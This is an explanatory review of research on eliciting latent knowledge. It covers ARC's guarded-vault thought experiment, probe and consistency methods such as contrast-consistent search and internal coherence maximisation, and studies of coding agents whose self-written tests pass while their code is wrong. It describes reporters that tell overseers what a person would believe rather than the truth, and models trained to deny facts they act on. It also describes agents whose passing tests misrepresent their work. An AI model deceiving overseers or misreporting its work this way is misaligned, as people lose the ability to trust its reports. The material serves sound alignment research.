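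| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

(The report gives 0.5% for both in the simulator's case, but that appears to be the share among nights when the diamond looks safe.)

When the diamond looks safe, a person considers tampering and a successful defence about equally likely, and has little reason to think both happened. The human simulator reproduces this judgement, so its answers almost never report both events together. Nothing in the vault would cause this pattern, so reviewers could penalise it.

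A reporter could learn to pass this test too. It could start with the simulated human's answers, find pairs of events that look suspiciously related, and adjust its answers until the pattern disappears while keeping them consistent with the footage. It would need to know where people's models are wrong, but a model twice the size of the human one might be enough for that, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Faking consistency could then take less computing than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage.

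### Penalties for complexity and computing time

Designers could also try to make the human simulator more costly. During training, they would minimise

share of labels missed + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If neither reporter misses a label, the one with the smaller penalty wins. With the 20 mistaken labels in the earlier example, the direct translator starts 0.002 behind and has to make up the difference through a smaller penalty.

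Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a penalty as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a case where it would fail. One plausible case defeats the strategy, even if the case is unlikely to come up.

A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator, and it may not be. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model doesn't grow with the predictor. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, but the dictionary may grow as the predictor does. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the entry for "person" could be longer than the entire model of human reasoning.

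The report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Its imagined observers see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator stores rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly, so it is simpler when the objects are large enough.

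A penalty on computing time may work better. The predictor has already done the difficult reasoning, so the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage every time. But a lookup in a predictor with 10 trillion variables may be slow, and human-style reasoning may be quick in the cases that people can label. Harder cases don't necessarily help, since neither reporter could decipher an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever set of training cases would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

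Another proposal is to penalise reporters that use results the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that relies on it looks suspicious. But suppose a thief disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so may finish sooner than an honest one.

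Another difference is that the direct translator works only with its own predictor, while the human simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. Designers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they didn't match its own predictor. If that predictor is simple to describe, as one based on a few laws of physics might be, the check adds little complexity.

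The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describe the main types among 197 proposals. Several proposals rewarded reporters whose answers changed when the predictor's internal state changed but the footage did not. A human simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary for reasons unrelated to whether the diamond was missing.

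Another proposal penalized a reporter if its answer changed abruptly when the predictor's internal state changed only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a false screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator would abruptly switch from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator would keep answering "gone". But if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny internal change that reverses the meaning, and the proposal would penalize the honest reporter for correctly changing its answer.

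Other contestants wanted to reward reporters whose answers helped a second AI system with some task. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide useful information in answers nobody can check, such as answers about the far side of the moon.

### A proof with a condition

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the system's own model, and a robustly capable system as one that acts optimally however circumstances change. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system's honest answers will be true, so rewarding true answers is a sensible way to try to train honesty.

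Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct, and every label they give is right. Outside training, some code contains flaws too subtle for them to notice. A system that reports whether code is correct and one that reports what the engineers would say earn the same reward in training, but they give different answers on that other code. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between capable systems may produce either one. The result is worse if the engineers make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, because every robustly capable system will then simulate the engineers.

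The title is broader than the theorem. The proof shows that an honest result isn't guaranteed, but it gives no probability of a dishonest one. It also doesn't apply to methods that favor some capable systems over others, as penalties on complexity and computing time are meant to do. But the proof assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so a dishonest result is possible even without an ontology mismatch.

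### Reasons to expect honest answers anyway

The counterexamples show only that each strategy could fail. Training might normally produce honest translation. A predictor that has worked out where the diamond is already contains the answer, and putting that answer into words may be easier than modelling a person who watches the footage. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible and report that optimists about alignment often assume something like it. Other optimists expect that people can rely on weaker systems, whose work they can still check in pieces, until those systems help solve the problem. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

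A partial solution may also be enough. Christiano and colleagues ask only for correct answers to questions whose meaning is clear, such as whether someone replaced a chair between 7:05 and 7:06. A reporter would not need to decide whether an object an AI had assembled from atoms counted as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues hope AI systems could use such answers to keep people safe while people work out the harder questions themselves. This seems reasonable for the vault, where everyone agrees what it means for the diamond to be gone. Such answers would not help the believer in ghosts, who didn't know what would count as getting what she wanted.

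"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" recommends that designers in practice train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator says only what a person would have concluded from the footage, so an alarm that no person would have raised probably comes from a reporter that isn't a human simulator. This argument fails if designers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. The method also works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering.

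### Experiments on models that give wrong answers

To test whether simple methods find the truth or copy the output, researchers need a model that contains correct information but gives wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a mistaken rule when the name was Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 23 + 45 = 78.

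The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on Alice's easiest questions. For those questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. This is the same ambiguity as with the vault's reporter. On Bob's hardest questions, the correct answer and the model's output differ, so testing a probe there can show which one it learned to detect.

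| Probe and test | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's answers, tested on Bob's hard questions | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers, tested on Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the test questions were harder than the training ones, the best probe closed 75% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. It closed 89% when they were not harder. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe whose answers are logically consistent, closed 54% on the harder questions.

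Probes on the network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. This gives some support to penalising reporters for using late results. Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on the network's activity during Alice's easy questions, then used it to flag unusual activity. The better versions scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's, though their training included none of Bob's questions.

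These results give some support to the view that honest translation may be easy in practice, especially since the probes worked better on more capable models. But each model had to keep track of the correct answers because it needed them for Alice, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. ARC's counterexamples depend on the truth being harder to extract than a human's opinion, and nothing in this design made it so. The researchers also needed an answer key for every question to measure success, and people would not have one for the vault.

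In a later experiment, reported in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's training data or instructions, but the researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied three families of models that acted on a fact but denied knowing it. One adapted its replies to a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing that she was a woman. The most effective way to uncover such facts was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. A model can therefore deny knowing something that another way of asking reveals. This problem is easier than the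 vault, because the researchers had planted the facts and could tell when a guess was right.

Two preprints from 2026 propose other ways to extract a model's knowledge. *MechELK* claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive. This figure doesn't show how often the method reports knowledge that the model lacks. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using an external probe. If that persona learned only from disclosures that people could verify, it could still learn to say what people would believe rather than what the model knows.

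## Language models labelled by their own consistency

In the guarded vault example, people used consistency to test a reporter's answers. Other methods use consistency to choose the answers, without human labels. Researchers can evaluate these methods on questions that have an answer key by hiding the key until the answers are chosen, then counting how often the most consistent answers were right. On some tasks the methods do almost as well as training on the key itself, but on others they do no better than guessing.

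### Pairs of opposite statements

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding knowledge in a language model even when its output is false. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on people's ratings may pick up errors that the raters can't see. The method, contrast-consistent search, therefore uses the network's internal activity instead of its output. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

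Each question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The language model processes both, and the researchers record its activity at the last word. The most obvious difference between the two records is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" record from every "Yes" record and do the same for "No". A probe then gives each text a probability *p* of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

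[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could reduce that term to 0 by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
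| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, cats are mammals, and in the second they aren't, but both rows have the same loss. The method can therefore sort texts into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities and kept the more accurate one, which required an answer key. They also describe a way to identify the true group without a key, in principle, using statements joined by "and".

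The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had been trained on nine of those sets. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were little affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe on its internal activity still scored 83.8%, so that activity continued to separate right answers from wrong ones even as the model's output got worse.

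### Any yes-or-no property will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Choose any property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let *h* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is

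[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because the first bracket cancels out and either h or 1 − h is always 0. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers. All of them have a loss of 0, and only one matches the answer key.

The same problem arises with less extreme probabilities. Swapping the two probabilities in a pair, as in the first two rows of the table, reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged. A trained probe's answers to any selection of questions could therefore be reversed without affecting its loss. Farquhar and colleagues correct the loss for a bias towards low probabilities, then prove this result for a slightly different change, which subtracts each probability from 1.

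These proofs show that wrong solutions exist, but they don't show that training will find them. The probe is only a weighted sum of the network's activity, so it can't produce most of the possible sets of answers. Which set it learns depends on which features are most prominent in that activity. Truth could be one of them, but nothing in the loss makes this more likely.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

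To see what the probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the words were added. In many of the 50 runs, contrast-consistent search had instead learned to perfectly separate prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Two simpler methods, which look for the largest differences in the network's activity and ignore consistency, did the same.

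Real data rarely contain such an odd feature, so the researchers next inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company, but it did not include her answer for the text being classified. Nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then gave the wrong answers Alice would give for companies and mostly correct answers for everything else. Such a probe resembles the vault's human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. The two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

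A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the network still contained the information the researchers wanted. The labels showed which of the network's many features the researchers meant.

The evidence about Alice has some weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word attributed to her matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion. With a model given extra training in following instructions, the researchers also had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a similar result.

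Consistency may not explain the method's successes. Contrast-consistent search agreed with one of the simpler methods more often than their accuracies would predict if the two were independent. According to an earlier analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite, the simpler method was 97–98% as effective in the original experiments. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and the method then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

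### Labels that predict one another

A later method, internal coherence maximisation, is much more accurate. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a language model label a whole set of claims and measure how well it can predict each label from all the others. For claims *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, the score is

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

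The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea. Labels contradict each other when they break simple rules. For example, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. The number α, usually 50, sets how much predictability counts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

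1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works.) The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score behaves.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability × 50 | Contradictions | Score |
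|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.7 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row also follow a single idea, but treat "harmless" as meaning "harmful". They score lower than the first row only because the model has its own understanding of the word. The last row has the best score even though its labels contradict each other (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly, which rules out the labelling in the last row.

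The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor early choices. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps. The search can also revise earlier labels, and accuracy fell only moderately even when all the starting labels were wrong. The researchers then use the finished labels to train the model or include them in its prompt as examples.

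### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues compared the method with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from outside the model.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer to a general question true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
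| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the work on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. When the researchers simply asked the same models for answers, the models often did little better than guessing on the first three tasks, so the search extracted knowledge that ordinary prompting had missed.

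The third task is the closest to a test of what people want. Results were judged against a majority vote among four people, while the human training labels came from one person per pair of replies. Training on the model's own labels led to better agreement with the majority than training on the human labels did. On the fourth task, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have been much less accurate for training than the answer key.

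The team, many of whom worked at Anthropic, also used the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies without human help, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another reward model, built for Claude 4 Opus, gave the scores, so they don't directly show what users thought of the assistant.

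In a separate test of the reward models themselves, 5,000 machine-labelled pairs were more useful than 512 human-labelled pairs. But with Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels were better on average than 5,000 machine labels.

Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as those from the search but had their errors in random places, and models did worse with these. The researchers suspect that the search's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task. That would make them easier to learn from, but a mistaken understanding would then produce consistent errors throughout the set.

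### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected to be impossible, based on an imagined person who really likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and the answer key always marked that poem as better. The language model that labelled the pairs was told only to judge which poem was better, and internal coherence maximisation did no better than guessing.

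The search may have worked as intended, since labels that follow the model's own idea of a good poem could predict one another very well without contradiction. Someone who preferred poems about the sea would have given the same instruction, and the algorithm would have had no basis for labelling the poems differently. These two readers, like the two administrators with identical requests, want different things, and either could explain her preference in one sentence.

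Wen and colleagues conclude that their method works only for concepts that are *salient* to the model. Consistency recovers a concept that is already prominent in the model, which may not be the one the user means. The method works well for maths problems, where most people mean roughly the same thing by a correct solution, but people vary much more in what they mean by a better poem.

Nobody could guess the sun rule from the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary requests depend on something equally hard to guess. Many models could probably guess the exception for legal holds, for instance. Wen and colleagues still expect that designers will need people to write down the principles an assistant should follow and to check whether the model interprets them as intended.

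### Where the right answers come from

A model can improve without any new information about the answers. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, this is because the information was already in the model, which had learned a great deal from its original training data. This fits the earlier argument about self-checks, because a language model's representation of intent may already contain a lot about what people usually mean, and a search for coherent answers can bring out that information.

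The paper measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model gives to the whole set. In its example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest use mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of these four combinations accounts for 17.5% of people. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a score of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

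For any particular person, though, answering mayonnaise for both has a 70% chance of being wrong about both. If she says she puts mustard on her burgers, mayonnaise becomes the wrong answer for her fries too, and ketchup and "something else" are equally likely. Learning that one fact about her improves both answers more than any further search for coherence could.

The paper also proves a guarantee for a method that balances coherence against *N* correct labels. Let *L* be the number of bits needed to describe the complete set of correct answers, given what the model already expects. It is low if the correct answers seem natural to the model. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least

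1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this guarantees about 90% accuracy if L is 20 bits, but only about 37% if L is 1,000 bits. The rule about the sun could have a fairly low L, since a model might recognise the pattern after a few examples and predict the rest. A few labels could then be enough to teach the model this rule, which it would never arrive at by itself. The theorem doesn't cover searches with no labels, for which the paper offers a conjecture.

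### Less favourable tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments were too easy. In the usual test data, truth is the most prominent feature, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built data that lacked each of these properties. They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes, and a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute. The substitute repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels, and it had shown similar accuracy in earlier work.

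One experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Each statement also had a political leaning, which was unrelated to its accuracy. The prompt included a question about whether the statement was true, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This is more troubling than the result with the poems because the intended concept was stated explicitly in the prompt.

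More prominent distractions seem to have reduced accuracy more. Canavan and colleagues took correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a character who agreed with one at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

Other experiments tested whether the methods could pick out malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones, as a real security system might have to. The score was the chance of ranking a safe command above a malicious one, so guessing would give 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method to score above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

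The researchers also mixed maths solutions with claims about political values, which have no agreed answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the political claims as to the maths solutions, so a user relying on that confidence would not learn that some of her questions had no settled answer.

Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easy task, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their data were unrealistic and that they didn't test methods like Wen and colleagues', which fine-tune the model on its own labels. They worry most that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would turn to unsupervised methods when they had no correct answers to check against.

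### Consistency as a general training objective

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely. Training usually scores one answer at a time, so it misses problems that appear only across several answers. Suppose one user asks a chatbot to confirm that the flavouring MSG is harmful, another asks it to confirm that MSG is safe, and it agrees with both. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but they can't both be right.

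Their proposal scores related answers together. A function φ is 0 if two answers are compatible and −1 if they aren't, and training maximises

ordinary training objective + λ × average of φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. A model that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs has an average φ of −0.4, and training would push this towards 0. Checking whether two answers conflict is often easier than writing a correct one, and it may not require an answer key. Pres and colleagues show that the same formula covers many other goals, such as giving the same answer to a reworded question, working out what follows from a new fact, and making a model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour.

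The argument seems strongest for problems like the one with MSG, where a contradiction shows that at least one user received a bad answer. But φ would be 0 both for a model that told everyone MSG is harmful and for one that told everyone it is safe. Pres and colleagues recognise that a model could satisfy a consistency measure unhelpfully, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They also note that training a model to report its confidence accurately requires an outside source of correct answers.

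Someone also has to decide which requests should receive matching answers. Suppose one administrator asks an agent to delete all backups older than 90 days, and another makes the same request but mentions that her company is being sued. If φ treats the lawsuit as an irrelevant detail about the user, the agent will learn in training to handle both requests the same way and delete the backups on legal hold.

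Pres and colleagues consider a related objection, that their proposal only moves the difficulty into choosing φ. They reply that relationships between answers are usually easier to specify than correct behaviour, and that language models can judge many of them. This would make the method much easier to use. But if the judging model and the agent both wrongly treat lawsuits as unimportant, consistency training would make the agent repeat that mistake more reliably.

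## Coding agents whose tests repeat their misreading

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a software test needs an input and a judgement about what the output should be. When a coding agent writes its own tests, it supplies that judgement itself.

### One reading in the plan, the code and the tests

Suppose an agent turns the request about old backups into a script that deletes every file older than 90 days. It tests the script on one file that is 91 days old and one that is 89 days old, checking that only the first is deleted. These tests would catch a coding mistake such as a reversed comparison, but not the missing exception for legal holds, because neither file is on hold. Even if the 91-day-old file were on hold, the agent would write the test to expect its deletion, because that is how it understood the request.

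*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a case in which agents rebuilt standard command-line utilities, including *make*, which assembles large programs from their source files. Every test the agents wrote for *make* passed, but at first their version could build little beyond a simple C program. The agents had written both the tests and the code from the same specification. Attempts to build real software exposed the missing features, which took about another week to add and debug.

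*Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *interpretive lock-in* for an omission or mistake that the plan, program and tests share and that remains after revision. The term describes only these documents, not what happens inside the model.

### Thirty data tasks and no matches

Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 30 tasks from TPC-DS, a standard benchmark of questions a retailer might ask about its sales data. Each prompt described the tables, filters, calculations and output, but left out the reference query. The model wrote a plan, a program and a set of tests. The researchers compared the program's output with the stored output of the reference query, which the model never saw.

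They tried three procedures. In the first, the model wrote the plan, program and tests once. In the second, it saw which tests had failed and could revise the program up to twice. The third added an audit, in which the model listed the requirements in the prompt, checked whether the plan, program and tests covered each one, and revised all three.

| Procedure | Test suites that passed | Outputs that matched the reference | Average score for requirements met by the code | Average score for requirements covered by tests |
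|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| Revision after failed tests | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 79.1% | 84.8% |
| Revision after an audit | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 81.0% | 87.7% |

The audit improved the code's score on only 3 of the 30 tasks, though someone who saw only the test results would conclude that revision had fixed every remaining problem. The gain from the second procedure came entirely from one program that stopped crashing.

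The model understood its tasks better than the zeros suggest. An output counted as a match only if it had the same column names, number formats, column order and rows as the reference. Of the 30 mismatches after the audit, the researchers attributed 18 to column names or numerical precision that the prompt did not specify. In one task, the model's tests required a column called "total_sales", while the reference called it "sum(sales)", a difference few users would call a misreading. Another 11 mismatches concerned requirements that the model could have inferred from the prompt, and the last was a crash.

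These labels don't fully explain the mismatches. When the researchers ignored column names, converted the numbers to a common format and sorted the rows, 27 of the 30 outputs still didn't match. Some of the remaining differences may depend on details that the prompt left out, so it is unclear how many programs broke a requirement the model had enough information to meet.

The references could have been wrong too, so the researchers reran the reference queries and reproduced 28 of the 30 stored outputs. For those 28 tasks, every program whose test suite passed still failed to match the reference output. The researchers also had the model redo ten selected tasks from scratch under each of the three procedures. None of the 30 results matched the reference output, although 25 of the test suites passed.

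Because no program matched, every passing suite was necessarily a false pass. The study therefore can't show whether these tests could separate correct programs from incorrect ones better than chance. It also used one model, with one main attempt at each task.

### A price that passed every test

The fourth TPC-DS query compares how customers' spending through different sales channels changed from one year to the next. After the audit, the model's program passed all ten of the model's tests, even though it used the list price of a single item while the reference used the list price multiplied by the quantity.

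The same thing happened when the model started this task again from scratch. The audit led it to repair a fault in its test data, but it left the wrong price formula in the program. The right and wrong formulas gave the same growth ratio with the small numbers in the test data.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the program has to list customers whose catalogue spending grew faster than their spending in shops.

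| Customer | Channel | First year | Second year | Growth using the price of one item | Growth using the amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test data | Shop | 2 items at $10 | 2 items at $20 | 2 times | 2 times |
| In the test data | Catalogue | 2 items at $10 | 2 items at $30 | 3 times | 3 times |
| In the real data | Shop | 1 item at $10 | 5 items at $10 | 1 time | 5 times |
| In the real data | Catalogue | 1 item at $10 | 1 item at $20 | 2 times | 2 times |

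The customer in the test data belongs on the list under both formulas, so the test passes. The program will also list the second customer, even though her spending grew much faster in shops. Adding a hundred test customers who buy the same quantity every year wouldn't reveal the error. A customer who bought one item one year and five the next could reveal it, but only if the expected answer used the right formula. If the agent worked out that answer from the price of one item, the wrong program would pass the test and a correct one would fail.

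Liu and colleagues examined 52 requirements that the programs broke after the audit even though their test suites passed. No test covered 24 of them. Tests for another 13 checked only part of the requirement, and tests for 11 checked the output against a format that the program itself had chosen. In 3 cases, the test data couldn't distinguish correct behavior from incorrect behavior, as with the prices. The test repeated the program's faulty logic in only 1 case. Most of the shared mistakes were therefore omissions from the tests rather than false answers that the tests confirmed. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, partly because they didn't keep the labels they had assigned separately before settling disagreements.

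Revision can also introduce new errors that the tests miss. In one of the fresh attempts, the audit led the model to correct part of how its program handled returned goods, but the revised program also began dropping rows that had no match in another table. Its score for meeting requirements fell from 50% to 40%, though all 21 tests passed.

Liu and colleagues suggest writing tests from the stated requirements before looking at the program, then keeping those tests fixed during revision. They warn that having a different person or model write the tests isn't enough if the tests and the program are based on the same ambiguous specification.

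### Tests that change along with the code

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took almost the opposite approach. Their agent writes tests before code and can then revise both, for up to ten rounds. They tried it with three models on 455 functions from eight Python projects, and judged each function by its project's own tests, which the agent couldn't see.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
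|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code once, without tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Review and revise the code, without tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Write tests first, then revise only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Write tests first, then revise both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Keeping the agent's first tests unchanged helped less than rereading the code for two of the three models, probably because those tests contained mistakes that the agent then had to satisfy. This doesn't refute the advice from Liu and colleagues, because they recommend freezing tests that come from a clear statement of the requirements, while Yu and colleagues froze tests that came from the agent's first guess.

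Over the ten rounds, more of the agent's test suites accepted the correct version of the function, and they detected more of the faults that the researchers planted in it. Some of this improvement may have come from the surrounding project, which the agent could search for clues about what the function was supposed to do.

Most of the remaining failures were functions that passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. Yu and colleagues say the code and tests *co-evolve* until they agree with each other but both miss part of the intended behaviour. The agent damaged good code to satisfy a bad test, or discarded a good test to protect bad code, in at most 8.1% of any model's failures.

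To find out what was wrong with the tests, the researchers ran them on the correct function. It passed some of the test suites, so those were valid but too weak to tell it apart from the agent's version. It failed others, so at least one expected result in each of those was wrong. Both problems occurred with all three models. Wrong expected results may be common on other tasks too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites that a correct human-written program passed only 30–56% of the time.

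The models also differed in when they stopped. DeepSeek rarely stopped after its first successful test run. It kept strengthening its tests and gained the most from the extra rounds. Qwen sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing.

### Self-tests that only confirm

An agent can also misread a request by adding a requirement that isn't there. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write *verifiers*, programs that decide whether any proposed solution to a task is acceptable. They ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases from 222 tasks, including several valid solutions to most tasks. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones.

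One task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. An agent wrote a verifier that rejected changes to certain source files, although the task allowed them. It then tested the verifier with a bad fix and with a good fix that left those files unchanged. The verifier rejected the bad fix and accepted the good one, so the agent saw no problem.

Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. The agent confirms that its verifier accepts the solution it had in mind but never tests whether the verifier's other conditions come from the task. Adding more good fixes in the same file would not help, nor would adding bad fixes, which the verifier should reject anyway.

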